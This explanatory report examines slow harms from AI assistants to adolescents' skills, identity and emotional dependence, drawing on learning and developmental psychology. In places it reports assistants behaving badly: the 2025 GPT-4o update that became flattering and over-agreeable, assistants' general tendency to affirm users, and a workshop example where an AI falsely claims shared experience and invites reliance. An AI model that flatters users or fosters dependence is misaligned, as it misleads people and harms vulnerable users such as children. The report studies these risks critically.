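# Slow harms from AI assistants: long-run effects on skills, identity and dependence

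## What a slow harm is and why tests of single conversations miss it

A slow harm is damage that builds up over many interactions and may be absent or invisible in each one. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could cause slow harms in people who use them for months or years. These harms would show in what people can do unaided, how they make decisions and whom they turn to for comfort.

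Suppose a 14-year-old asks an assistant for the answers to her algebra homework, then for the outline of an essay, then for the essay. She asks what to text a friend who has stopped replying. Late at night she asks whether she will be all right, and the assistant answers kindly and suggests talking to her parents. After two years she has had thousands of these exchanges, and a reviewer who opened any one of them would find nothing to flag. At 16 she may be unable to write an essay alone, unsure what she thinks of a quarrel until she has asked the assistant, and uneasy when the service is down. Or she may be fine, with better marks and less worry than she would otherwise have had, and a reviewer could not tell which from the transcripts alone.

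Her habits are common. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews media for families, surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) breaks the results down by age. It reports that 36% of nine-year-olds have used one, rising to 73% of children by 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots. Among teenagers, 47% use one at least weekly.

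*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how individually acceptable replies could add up to harm. In its example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading of events. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps endorsing the same account and learns which explanations the user accepts, until the user finds other readings harder to consider. The paper offers this as a scenario to investigate, without evidence that it happens in any given system. The scenario shows why counting bad replies would not measure the harm, since there may be no bad replies, and one well-judged reply late in the series could still reverse the effect.

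### Skills, judgment and dependence

Slow harms from assistants fall into three kinds, and each is easy to confuse with a mere change of habit.

Harm to skills has two forms. Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of use. Failure to acquire means never gaining the skill, because a tool did the work that would have been practice. Both result from missed practice, which a transcript doesn't show. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Google, calls the decay "invisible within any individual session". The two forms also need different tests. Deskilling shows up as a drop from a person's own earlier level. A 14-year-old who never learned to build an argument has no earlier level to drop from, and her essays may even improve a little each year, so only a comparison with similar pupils who did the practice would reveal the gap.

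Losing a skill is often harmless. Hardly anyone misses being able to remember telephone numbers. The loss matters when a person needs the skill because the tool is unavailable, or needs it to notice the tool's mistakes.

The concern with identity and judgment is that a person adopts values, decisions or a self-image from the assistant instead of working them out herself. The trouble begins if she stops looking at alternatives or can no longer say why she holds a view. Changing her mind on advice is not a sign of this. People do it all the time, and Li and colleagues point out that a user can gain from changing a view for good reasons. This kind of harm is probably the hardest to measure, because there is no correct answer for who a 16-year-old ought to become.

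Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort and feeling distressed when it is unavailable. Hours of use are a poor measure of it. A boy who opens the app twice a week but cannot get through a bad night without it is closer to dependence than one who has a habit of chatting every evening for enjoyment but doesn't mind when the app is down.

Li and colleagues propose naming the adverse outcome first and then examining how it relates to AI use, a rule that helps with all of these cases. Change alone doesn't prove harm, because a good assistant is supposed to change people, for example by making them more confident or less lonely. Choosing which outcome counts as adverse is partly a value judgment. Reasonable people disagree about whether mental arithmetic is worth keeping, and Li and colleagues want that choice to be open to challenge along with the data.

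### How training and testing miss a trend

Developers build an assistant by first training a model to predict text, then refining it with ratings. People compare candidate answers, or users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. Often the ratings come from a preference model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, rather than directly from people.

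The 14-year-old wants to be done with algebra, so she gives the full solution a thumbs-up. A hint that kept her working on the problem for twenty minutes might have helped her more in the June exam, but she has no way to rate the answer then. The kind reply at midnight also gets a good rating, and deserves it, but a rater who sees only that reply can't know that it is the two-hundredth. More generally, Mitchell and colleagues argue that existing reinforcement learning for language models, the stage of training that uses such ratings as a reward, takes account only of people's immediate preferences and ignores how those preferences may deteriorate over a long period.

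OpenAI ran into a version of this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flattering and over-agreeable. The company withdrew the update about a week later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. The episode is good evidence that training on short-term feedback can make a model flatter users. It is weaker evidence about slow harm, because the flattery was obvious in single replies and drew complaints almost at once. Milder flattery might have drawn no complaints. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, but that would only partly help, because a pupil can be satisfied for two years with an assistant that does her homework.

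Safety tests similarly miss slow harms. Developers publish many of their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers tests with single prompts, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and with longer conversations in which another Claude model plays a user with a persona and a goal. Graders check whether the model behaved appropriately throughout each conversation. These longer tests catch some drift, and Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. But each test still covers only one conversation, so it can't show how relying on the model would affect a student's exam results a year later.

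Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times. If all ten signs appear in one conversation, they may reflect curiosity or an exploratory discussion of the topic. If one appears in each of ten weekly sessions, they may point to a more dangerous pattern. The amount of text is about the same, but the second case spans ten weeks. A reviewer who grades conversations one at a time would examine the first case closely and pass every session in the second. Giving the model a memory does not automatically fix this, because the model also has to register how much time has passed. Studies from 2023 to 2025 that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that language models did this poorly even when the dates were available, though newer models may do better.

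OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a partial exception. It describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports tests of it on self-harm and violence. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on when the system should write a safety summary and how long the model should take it into account. This approach suits dangers that show up in what a user writes, but a decline in someone's ability to plan an essay produces no warning sign for the system to collect.

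OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance, including with examples specific to users under 18. One such test, introduced in October 2025, scored whether the model's output broke company policy on unhealthy attachment. A model can pass this test while some of its users grow dependent, because the test scores what the model writes and doesn't measure how it affects users.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, tried to measure how much short tests overlook. Their motivating example is a child using a study coach that at first encourages persistence and questions. Over some weeks, the child avoids independent work, judges their own worth by the coach's feedback and goes less often to parents, teachers or friends for help. The researchers ran six models with simulated users from four age groups, for 30 simulated days each,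 and scored each day for safety from 0 to 4. Depending on the model, only 37.5% to 55.6% of runs had a 30-day average at or above their day-one score. They conclude that short tests overestimate safety, most of all with 14- to 18-year-olds.

That measure is weaker than it looks. Every run passes on day one by definition. If daily scores varied randomly around a fixed level, about half the runs would still fail by day 30, because about half would have started above that level by chance. The gap between adolescents and the other age groups was also only a few points out of 100. The users were simulated and no children took part, so even a real decline would be only in the models' replies.

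### What different studies can show

A survey can link AI use to poor mental health without showing that one causes the other. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,500 school students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a US mental health organisation. Students who turned to AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health. This is a correlation, meaning that the two tend to occur together. The chatbots may have made matters worse, or students who already felt bad may have gone looking for a chatbot (reverse causation). A third factor, such as a divorce at home, may also have caused both (confounding). Kayla Anderson of the JED Foundation told NPR that the data leave it unclear whether AI use contributes to distress or follows from it. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina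 who had no part in the survey, thinks, based on preliminary data from other researchers, that each may contribute to the other.

A cohort study improves on a single survey by following the same people for months or years, without assigning what they do. If researchers measure loneliness in September and chatbot use through the winter, they know which came first. But something else, such as a divorce at home, could still have caused both. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference too large to be luck comes from the condition.

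Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers randomised. If they assign people to a voice or text chatbot but let them choose how long to talk, comparing heavy users with light ones shows only a correlation. Trials also have practical limits. Participants drop out, people who know their chats are being logged may behave differently, and no ethics board would let a researcher assign children to five years of emotional support from a chatbot.

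Effect size expresses how big a difference is. The usual measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Suppose pupils who practised alone average 70 on a test taken without the assistant, and pupils who practised with it average 66. If the standard deviation is 10, the effect size d (the gap divided by the standard deviation) is 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil who practised alone would beat about 66% of the pupils who had help. At a d of 0.1, that falls to 54%. No parent would notice a difference that small in one child, but it might matter to a school system with millions of pupils.

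An average can also hide opposite effects. An assistant that helps one teenager reflect and draws another into asking for reassurance every night could show an average effect of zero. This is one reason to track how each person changes as well as compare people with each other. The two methods can produce opposite results. People who take painkillers have more headaches than people who don't, yet each of them usually feels better after the pill. Similarly, heavy chatbot users could be lonelier than light users even if every one of them feels less lonely after a chat. Tracking one person rules out differences that stay fixed, such as temperament or family background, but not the effects of other changes in the same month, and a 14-year-old changes a lot in a month.

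Assistants like ChatGPT are too new for any study to have followed a person using them from childhood to adulthood. The controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues review lasted between three and twelve weeks. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and a child who was nine then is about 13 now. A study that had enrolled nine-year-olds that year would have to run until 2031 to follow them to age 18, and by then they would have grown up with a series of different assistants.

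## Learned helplessness and the part effort plays in gaining skill

Until someone has followed users of AI assistants for years, predictions about them have to rest on older research into control, effort and practice. One term from that research is learned helplessness, which means passivity after experiencing events that one's actions could not control. The experiments behind the term put animals in a very different position from that of someone whose assistant does what they ask, even though the term seems to fit the worry about assistants exactly.

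### Seligman and Maier's dogs

Research on learned helplessness began when two students in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania found by accident that dogs which had received electric shocks in one apparatus later failed to learn a very easy escape in another (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023, *From helplessness to controllability*). Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, also graduate students there, suspected that the shocks had this effect only because the dogs could not control them. They tested this in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967) with three groups of eight dogs.

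The experimenters strapped the dogs into a hammock with a panel on either side of the head. Eight dogs received 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart, and could end each shock by pressing a panel. Another eight received 64 shocks of the same average length, but their panels did nothing. After about 30 shocks, most of these dogs stopped pressing. A third group of eight received no shocks at this stage.

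A day later, each dog had ten trials in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could end the shock by jumping the barrier. Dogs whose panels had worked failed to escape on an average of 2.63 trials, about the same as the 2.25 for dogs with no earlier shocks. Dogs whose panels had done nothing failed on an average of 7.25, and six of those eight dogs failed nine or ten times. When the researchers retested these six a week later, five failed on every trial.

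Eight dogs per group is a small sample, but the design is good. The dogs with panels that stopped the shock and the dogs with panels that did nothing received the same amount of shock, so pain alone cannot explain why only the second group became passive.

Seligman and Maier's explanation turned on a comparison of two probabilities, which can be written as a difference:

control = P(relief | act) − P(relief | no act)

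A dog could make relief more likely by pressing a working panel, but nothing it did helped if the panel was dead. The theory was that dogs with a dead panel learned this, expected it to hold in the new box too, and so had little reason to try. The earlier learning also made it harder for them to notice that things had changed. Some of the passive dogs jumped the barrier once, which ended the shock, but then went back to enduring it.

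A further experiment showed that earlier control over shocks could protect a dog from the effects of inescapable ones. Nine dogs spent a first day escaping shocks in the two-compartment box, received inescapable shocks in the hammock on the second day, and still escaped normally on the third. Dogs that started with the inescapable shocks did much worse. Seligman and Maier then added a group whose first-day shocks in the box did not depend on jumping, and those dogs also did badly, so earlier shocks helped only if the dog had been able to stop them. The researchers later called this protection "immunization".

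Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found a similar pattern in people. Volunteers exposed to either inescapable noise or insoluble problems were afterwards worse at both escaping noise and solving anagrams. The insoluble problems are the part of this early work that most resembles classroom work.

### The 2016 reversal

One problem for the theory was that the effect usually wore off within two or three days. If animals had learned that nothing they did mattered, it should have lasted. In *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman concluded that "the original theory got it backward". In the revised theory, passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and animals can learn that they have control.

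The brain circuit behind this has two main parts, the dorsal raphe nucleus in the brainstem and the medial prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Prolonged shock strongly activates cells in the dorsal raphe, which release serotonin in areas that govern fear and escape. The animal becomes more fearful and less inclined to flee. If its own action ends the shock, the medial prefrontal cortex detects the connection and sends signals that quiet the dorsal raphe. The shocks leave the dorsal raphe oversensitive for only a few days, which would explain why the effect is brief.

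The best evidence comes from rats that could stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Baratta and colleagues write that when researchers switched off the medial prefrontal cortex during the shocks, the rats turned the wheel as well as ever but were later as passive as rats that had had no control. When researchers instead activated the same region in rats whose wheels did nothing, those rats later escaped normally. So protection against later passivity depended on activity in this region, even when that activity didn't match the control the rat had.

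Adolescent rats that could stop shocks by turning a wheel were still protected against the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, as adults. But most of this work used male rats. Control did not protect females, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit, which uses a different brain circuit. When researchers made females learn through the circuit that tracks what an action achieves, control protected them too.

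*Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a 2021 commentary, questions the reversal, arguing that the evidence is still insufficient to rule out that helplessness is learned. That seems fair, because rats shown to learn from having control may also learn from lacking it.

### Why the term fits AI use badly

The passive dogs had suffered something bad that they could not stop. The 14-year-old gets an essay nearly every time she asks for one and gets nothing if she doesn't ask, so by the formula above she has a great deal of control and is not helpless in the 1967 sense.

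The formula gives a different answer if the act is her own work on the essay. If the essay turns out equally good whether she struggles with it for an hour or not at all, her effort makes no difference to the result, even though her request does. At the end of their paper, Seligman and Maier raised the related question of whether an animal that had received rewarding brain stimulation regardless of its behaviour would be slower to learn to press a bar for it. They also expected food that arrived whatever the animal did to interfere with later learning.

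The 2016 revision removes much of the reason to expect this. If passivity is a reaction to prolonged bad events, neither free food nor an AI-written essay should cause it. Unearned rewards might still reduce effort in some other way. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that when hard work repeatedly leads to reward, the feeling of effort becomes rewarding in itself, and people then work harder at new tasks. A pupil who gets good marks without effort would miss that training. She might be cheerful, busy and quick to ask for help, but dislike doing anything hard alone. Trials that measure how soon people give up after getting help from AI test this far more directly than the animal experiments do.

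If the newer theory is right, an assistant that removed every difficulty from a childhood might leave the child less resilient. Activating the prefrontal circuit in rats without any shock did not immunize them, so protection seemed to need both adversity and a sense of control over it. Baratta and colleagues speculate that a person who experiences only positive events may not become immunized against adversity either. But applying results from rats given tail shocks to children is a large extrapolation, and a 14-year-old has many troubles that no chatbot can remove.

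A student could still develop real helplessness later. If the assistant has done her algebra for two years, she may sit in an exam where nothing she tries works, much like the volunteers who were given insoluble problems. Her helplessness would then be a result of the missing skill.

### Self-efficacy and proxy agency

Albert Bandura's concept of self-efficacy better describes what might change in her. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do what a task requires. *Exercise of Human Agency Through Collective Efficacy* treats it as the foundation of human agency, because people who don't believe they can produce the effects they want have little incentive to act. The belief can be too low or too high for a person's actual ability, and a capable pupil who thinks she can't write may never start.

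The task the belief is about also matters. An assistant can strengthen a student's belief that she can get a good essay written while leaving her belief that she can write one herself unchanged or weaker. A questionnaire that measured only her confidence about her essays would not distinguish the two beliefs.

Getting someone else to write an essay is an example of what Bandura calls proxy agency. *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, one of his later articles, describes it as influencing others who have the resources, knowledge and means to act on one's behalf. People do this when they lack direct control over something, and it is an active process. For example, a patient who chooses a surgeon is using a proxy, and no one expects her to have learned surgery herself.

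Delegating is reasonable for most tasks, but the person who delegates misses the practice. An adult who hands over her tax return loses little by this. A student who hands over an essay loses more, because the essay itself is usually thrown away and schools assign it mainly for the practice.

Proxy agency describes the risk more accurately than learned helplessness does. The user keeps acting and getting results, but the range of things she can do, or believes she can do, without the assistant may stop growing.

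### How much help a learner needs

Learners can still benefit from help. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help from an adult or a more capable peer. She learns little from tasks she can already do alone, and tasks above the zone are too hard for her even with help. On this view, good teaching uses tasks within the zone, and she should later be able to do alone what she now does with help.

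Scaffolding is help that is fitted to the learner and withdrawn as skill grows. VanLehn (2007) describes a study by Wood and Middleton in which young children learned to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give each child just enough information to move forward. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

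An assistant can, at least in principle, fit its help to the pupil. It can ask what she has tried, find the line where her algebra went wrong and give a hint about that line. Withdrawing help is harder. A tutor who thinks a child is ready can decline to help, whereas a general-purpose assistant will normally keep answering the same kind of question however often it is asked. Unless someone has set it up as a tutor, the pupil has to decide for herself to stop asking, and homework due tomorrow gives her a reason not to.

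#### Difficulties that help

She will probably also misjudge which kind of help is working. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow practice down but help people retain more. *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction* (Bjork and Bjork, 2023) lists four: varying the conditions of practice, mixing topics, spacing sessions out, and using tests in place of repeated reading.

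*Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) distinguishes between two strengths of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can bring something to mind now. Storage strength is how well she has learned it, meaning how well it connects with other things she knows. According to the paper, studying or recalling something adds less storage strength when retrieval strength is already high, so some forgetting helps her learn. If she has just read the solution to an equation, going over it again feels easy and adds little. If she comes back after a week, when she has half forgotten the method, recalling it is hard work and adds more.

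The classic experiment on self-testing, reported in Roediger and Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), shows the pattern. The 120 university students read short passages on the sun and on sea otters. They then reread one passage and, for the other, wrote down what they could remember, with no feedback. Five minutes later they recalled 81% of the reread passage and 75% of the tested one. But students who came back a week later recalled 42% of the reread passage and 56% of the tested one.

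A second experiment, with 180 students, made the contrast sharper. Each student had four study periods, and the groups differed in how many they spent reading the passage and how many recalling it.

| How students used the four periods | Times they read the passage | Predicted memory after a week (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
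| Three reading, one recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One reading, three recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

After a week, students who had read a passage about three times and tested themselves on it remembered roughly 50% more than students who had read it about 14 times. The effect size was 1.26, which is very large for research on learning. The students who only read remembered the least, though they had been the most confident that they would remember.

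Reading an assistant's clear answer is more like rereading than recall. If a student were tested that same evening, reading would look like the better method, and she would probably agree. The numbers may not carry over to assistants, though, because the students in the study were learning facts from a page of prose, and their final test had the same form as the practice tests. Writing an argument or solving an equation involves more than recall. Bjork and Bjork also note that researchers have done little to test spaced practice with children in classrooms, although spacing is among the most reliable findings in the field.

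Difficulty has no value in itself. Bjork and Bjork stress that a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the knowledge or skill to overcome it. A pupil who has never seen a quadratic equation learns very little from staring at one for twenty minutes.

#### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors, named the resulting problem the assistance dilemma. A tutor has to decide when to give information and when to hold it back so that the learner produces it herself. *Assistance dilemma*, a page from the research centre LearnLab, describes this as a central dispute in the "education wars" between direct instruction and learning by discovery. LearnLab thinks neither side will win outright. The best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows, and researchers have to use data to find it.

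A toy calculation shows why prior knowledge matters so much. Say that a pupil gains 3 points of skill from solving a problem alone, 2 from solving it with a hint, 1 from reading the solution, and nothing from failing. Her expected gain from an attempt is her chance of success times the points:

expected gain = P(success) × points for success

A strong pupil who succeeds 90% of the time alone can expect 2.7 points from working alone, which is more than the maximum of 2 she could earn with a hint. A middling pupil might succeed 20% of the time alone and 70% with a hint. She can expect 0.6 points alone and 1.4 with the hint, so the hint is best for her. A beginner with a 5% chance alone and a 30% chance with a hint can expect 0.15 points alone and 0.6 with the hint, so she should read the solution.

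The numbers are invented, and the model leaves things out. A failed attempt can prepare a learner to benefit from the explanation that follows, which would favour trying first. However, she could read several solutions in the time she spends struggling with one problem, which would favour reading. Even so, the same full solution can be the best help for one pupil and the worst for another, and a beginner who keeps improving will eventually move from the first group to the second.

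### Predictions about AI help

The theories largely agree about some uses of AI. They predict that help will build a student's skill if she tries the problem first, gets a hint about the step that stopped her, and solves a similar problem alone the following week. They predict no harm when help removes a difficulty unrelated to the skill, such as an unfamiliar word in the question or the formatting of a bibliography. They predict that help will hold her back when it replaces work she could have managed with effort. Her homework would look better straight away, and the loss would appear only in a later test taken without help.

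The distinction between storage and retrieval strength also leads to a prediction about existing skills. Bjork and Bjork hold that unused memories become hard to reach but do not decay. If that is true of skills like essay writing, an adult who has let an assistant write for her for two years may do badly on a first unaided test and then recover quickly with practice. A pupil who never learned to write essays would probably improve more slowly, because she would have no stored skill to recover. How fast each improves with practice could therefore help to distinguish deskilling from never having learned, even if both get the same low score at first.

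The theories disagree about complete beginners. Supporters of direct instruction would expect a beginner to gain from full worked solutions, while supporters of discovery would expect her to gain more from working things out. The puzzle study seems to count against showing learners everything, but those children were copying an assembly, and a written solution that explains each step may work better. An assistant can give either kind of help, so knowing only that a pupil uses AI for maths isn't enough to predict the effect on her skills.

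Early and easy success with an assistant could be valuable if belief in one's own ability is what gets people to act, especially for a pupil who has decided that she is bad at maths. But the memory experiments suggest that easy success makes people overrate what they have learned. Bjork and Bjork admit to having neglected motivation in their own work, and they cite research on physical skills in which people learned better when they felt they were succeeding. A difficulty that improves memory doesn't help a pupil who gives up on the subject because of it. It is also unclear how an assistant would affect a pupil's self-efficacy, which would fall if she credited the assistant for her good essays and rise, perhaps too far, if she credited herself.

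Finally, the theories differ on whether the effects would spread beyond the unpractised skill. The research on memory and scaffolding predicts that if the assistant does her algebra, only her algebra will suffer. Eisenberger's theory predicts that she would also put less effort into unrelated tasks, such as a hard puzzle or learning the guitar. The original helplessness theory could be stretched to predict the same, but the revised version gives no reason to expect it as long as her experience with the assistant is pleasant.

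## How adolescents form an identity, and what could disturb it

There is no correct answer to who a 16-year-old should become, so psychologists who study identity ask how she reached the answers she has.

### Erikson's account and Marcia's four statuses

The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson saw forming an identity as the main task of adolescence. Identity here means a person's sense of who she really is, and of being the same person in different settings and over time. *Dynamics of Identity Development in Adolescence* (Branje, de Moor and colleagues, 2021) describes how adolescents re-examine the identifications they formed as children, consider other possibilities and make new commitments. Erikson expected most of them to go through a period of crisis first.

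James Marcia made the theory measurable in 1966 by splitting it into two processes. Exploration means actively questioning different alternatives, and commitment means making a choice. *Identity Statuses throughout Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood* sets out the four statuses that follow:

| | Commitment | No commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploration** | Achievement | Moratorium |
| **No exploration** | Foreclosure | Diffusion |

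Two 17-year-olds both plan to become doctors. One considered teaching and spent a summer helping in a hospital before choosing medicine. This is called identity achievement. The other has two doctors for parents and has never considered another career. This is identity foreclosure, which means settling on values or a role taken from others without exploring alternatives. A classmate torn between medicine and music is in moratorium, and one who hasn't thought about a career is in diffusion.

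The two future doctors would describe the same plans, so foreclosure can be recognized only from how a person arrived at them. A person can also be foreclosed about work while still exploring in love. Branje and colleagues cite a study of young adults in which only 18% had strong commitments in both areas.

### Movement between the statuses

*Identity status change during adolescence and young adulthood* (Kroger, Martinussen and Marcia, 2010) pooled 124 studies published between 1966 and 2005. In the studies that followed the same people over time, on average 36% moved forward, broadly towards achievement, 15% moved backward and 49% kept the same status. In the studies that compared age groups, the share in moratorium rose steadily until age 19 and then fell. Foreclosure and diffusion became less common during the high school years and fluctuated after that. Many young adults had still not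 reached achievement.

About one adolescent in seven moved backward before chatbots existed, so a teenager who does so now may have done so anyway. Foreclosure normally declines during high school, so an assistant that cut exploration short could keep some teenagers in foreclosure who would otherwise have moved on, even if it pushed no one into it.

Later research also finds a lot of stability. In one study that Branje and colleagues review, which took daily measures in 15 separate weeks over five years, about half the adolescents had fairly strong and steady commitments, while the other half's commitments dipped in mid-adolescence. A five-year Dutch study found that when teenagers reconsidered their relationships more than usual in one year, their commitments in that area were stronger the next. This gives some support to Erikson's idea that commitment grows out of uncertainty. If he was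 right, an assistant that settles a teenager's doubts in five minutes may take away useful uncertainty. The pattern didn't appear for education, where weak commitments came first and more reconsideration followed.

Uncertainty can also go on too long. *Daily Identity Dynamics in Adolescence Shaping Identity in Emerging Adulthood*, which covers 11 years, describes a subgroup who were still struggling in moratorium as young adults.

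Foreclosure seems to persist in adulthood. *Change Within Stability* tracked 105 people between the ages of 25 and 39 and found 15 who were in foreclosure at all four interviews. After 29, moves between foreclosure and achievement were rarer than chance would predict. The sample was small, and many people are presumably content in a family business they never considered leaving. But the study suggests that someone who reaches her late twenties without exploring may not do so later.

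### Why the same exposure might do more at 12 than at 30

A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it would have earlier or later. Vision is the standard example. A baby with a cataract can have lasting poor sight even after surgeons remove it, whereas an adult usually sees well again after the same operation.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a report based on published research and consultations with experts and companies, collects evidence that the adolescent brain is still pruning some connections and insulating others. Systems that respond to reward and emotion mature before the prefrontal systems that support planning and impulse control. Adolescents reason well in neutral situations but take more risks when social feedback or an immediate reward is involved, and how strongly they weigh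 feedback is still changing.

These measurements mostly show that teenagers are more responsive to social feedback at the time. For adolescence to be a sensitive period for identity, the effects would also have to last longer than they do in adults. To test that directly, researchers would have to give 12-year-olds and 30-year-olds the same experience and compare them years later. The idea that adolescence is a sensitive period for AI's effects on identity is therefore an inference.

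Adolescents' circumstances, and not only their brains, are a reason for concern. A 30-year-old who asks an assistant about a quarrel has a job, old friends and perhaps a partner, and can compare its advice with what she already knows about herself. A 12-year-old has less to compare it with, and she will soon choose school subjects and friends that affect her later choices. But she also has more years to change course.

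The evidence differs on which years matter most. Anne Maheux, the psychologist who commented on the JED Foundation's survey, says in Carolina Stories' *Ask a Professor* that she believes 10- to 14-year-olds are the most vulnerable. But in the pooled studies moratorium peaks at 19, so an assistant that interfered with exploration might do the most damage in the late teens. Both could be true if younger children are more trusting and older ones have more identity decisions to make. Long-term studies of social media have looked for similar age differences and offer a partial comparison.

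### How an assistant could interfere

#### Answers that come too early

Suppose a 13-year-old girl asks an assistant what sort of person she is. The assistant remembers months of chats about her trouble with algebra and her short stories, and tells her that she is a creative person who isn't really suited to maths. The answer is kind and plausible, but she hears it before she has tried the physics club or met anyone who likes both maths and writing. If she drops maths because of it, she has made a commitment without exploring, which is known as foreclosure. Usually, foreclosure is described as a teenager adopting her parents' plans. Here the assistant's answer would be based on her own remarks, so she might end up stuck with her first guess about herself.

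In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 viewpoint in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker warn of "overtrust" and worry that students will hand over cognitive and emotional work that helps them trust their own ideas. In a study of voice assistants that they cite, 41% of children aged 6 to 10 believed they could trust the assistant with a secret. Qiu, Wang and colleagues interviewed pupils in Shanghai for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025). One pupil said that if she was unsure about a test question and chose B, and the chatbot said D, she would "definitely believe it". It is unknown whether teenagers accept a chatbot's account of their character as readily.

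An assistant could also do the reverse and prolong indecision. *The synthetic position*, a theoretical article, describes a hypothetical final-year student choosing between a secure job at home and a riskier one in another city. She asks a chatbot to argue both sides, then to speak as the person she might be in ten years on each path. By the early hours she has a better account of her situation than she could have written herself, but she still hasn't decided. In Marcia's terms she is in moratorium, so a study that measured only foreclosure would miss cases like hers.

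#### Agreement in place of friction

When a teenager describes a quarrel, a friend may say, "Well, you do cancel on her a lot." An assistant has heard only the teenager's side and is likely to sympathise. Neugnot-Cerioli explains that the friend's reply might matter because it isn't what the teenager expected, which prompts her to revise her assumptions and behave differently next time.

Another viewpoint in *JAMA Pediatrics*, *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (Nagata, Memon and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI typically affirms the user's perspective, which deprives adolescents of chances to work through disagreements. It adds that relationships with AI involve no negotiation or sacrifice. In a separate viewpoint in the same journal, the psychologist Cindy Liu and her co-authors start from attachment theory, which holds that people get their sense of safety from caregivers and close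 family. According to NBC Palm Springs' *The Robot Friend?*, they fear that teenagers who process their feelings with a technology that mainly validates them will struggle to build resilience and empathy.

Research supports the claim that chatbots tend to agree with people, and adolescents learn from social feedback. The idea that this agreement harms teenagers is still theoretical. Teenagers still have classmates, siblings and teachers who will contradict them, and nobody has measured how much disagreement they need or how much of it a chatbot removes. Nagata and colleagues themselves write that there is "little to no empirical evidence" on the health effects of generative AI. Some teenagers also find the agreement unsatisfying. One of the Shanghai pupils called conflict "a crucial part of emotional experience" and dismissed unconditional compliance as short-term and unreliable.

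Making assistants less flattering would address only part of this worry. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* points out that a chatbot can disagree with a child but has no needs she must consider. She never has to comfort it or make up with it after hurting its feelings.

#### Rehearsed relationships in place of real ones

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and four co-authors published a commentary in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* in 2026. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* summarises its two main concerns. "Relational displacement" happens when adolescents talk to an AI instead of having a difficult conversation with a friend, parent or partner, and so miss the practice. "Maladaptive relational learning" means coming to expect from people what a chatbot provides, such as instant replies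 and constant validation.

The commentary draws on surveys in which 42% of US adolescents had used chatbots for purposes related to friendship and 19% for romantic relationships, and on teenagers' own accounts, such as going to a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner. This evidence shows that teenagers use chatbots in these ways, but it can't show that they lost any skill as a result. Asking a chatbot how to apologise, for example, may well lead to a better apology.

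How much displacement is possible depends on how much time adolescents spend with AI. Among Danish high school students who used AI for social support, 82% did so only a couple of times a month. But Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* reports that 19% of US teenagers who had tried AI companions spent at least as much time with them as with their real friends. Displacement seems a plausible worry for a minority like that 19%, but a weak one for most of the Danish students.

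The manner of a reply may matter as well as its advice. At a workshop that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, specialists compared two AI answers to a teenager whose best friend was jealous of her other friendships. Both recommended a calm talk and suggested nearly the same words for it. In one, the AI also claimed to have gone through the same thing "at your age" and asked her to report back so that they could plan the next message together. The specialists consistently judged this warmer version riskier. This is expert opinion, and the workshop did not test how teenagers behave. But Neugnot-Cerioli also cites a study in which adolescents with poorer relationships and more stress were especially drawn to chatbots with a relational style.

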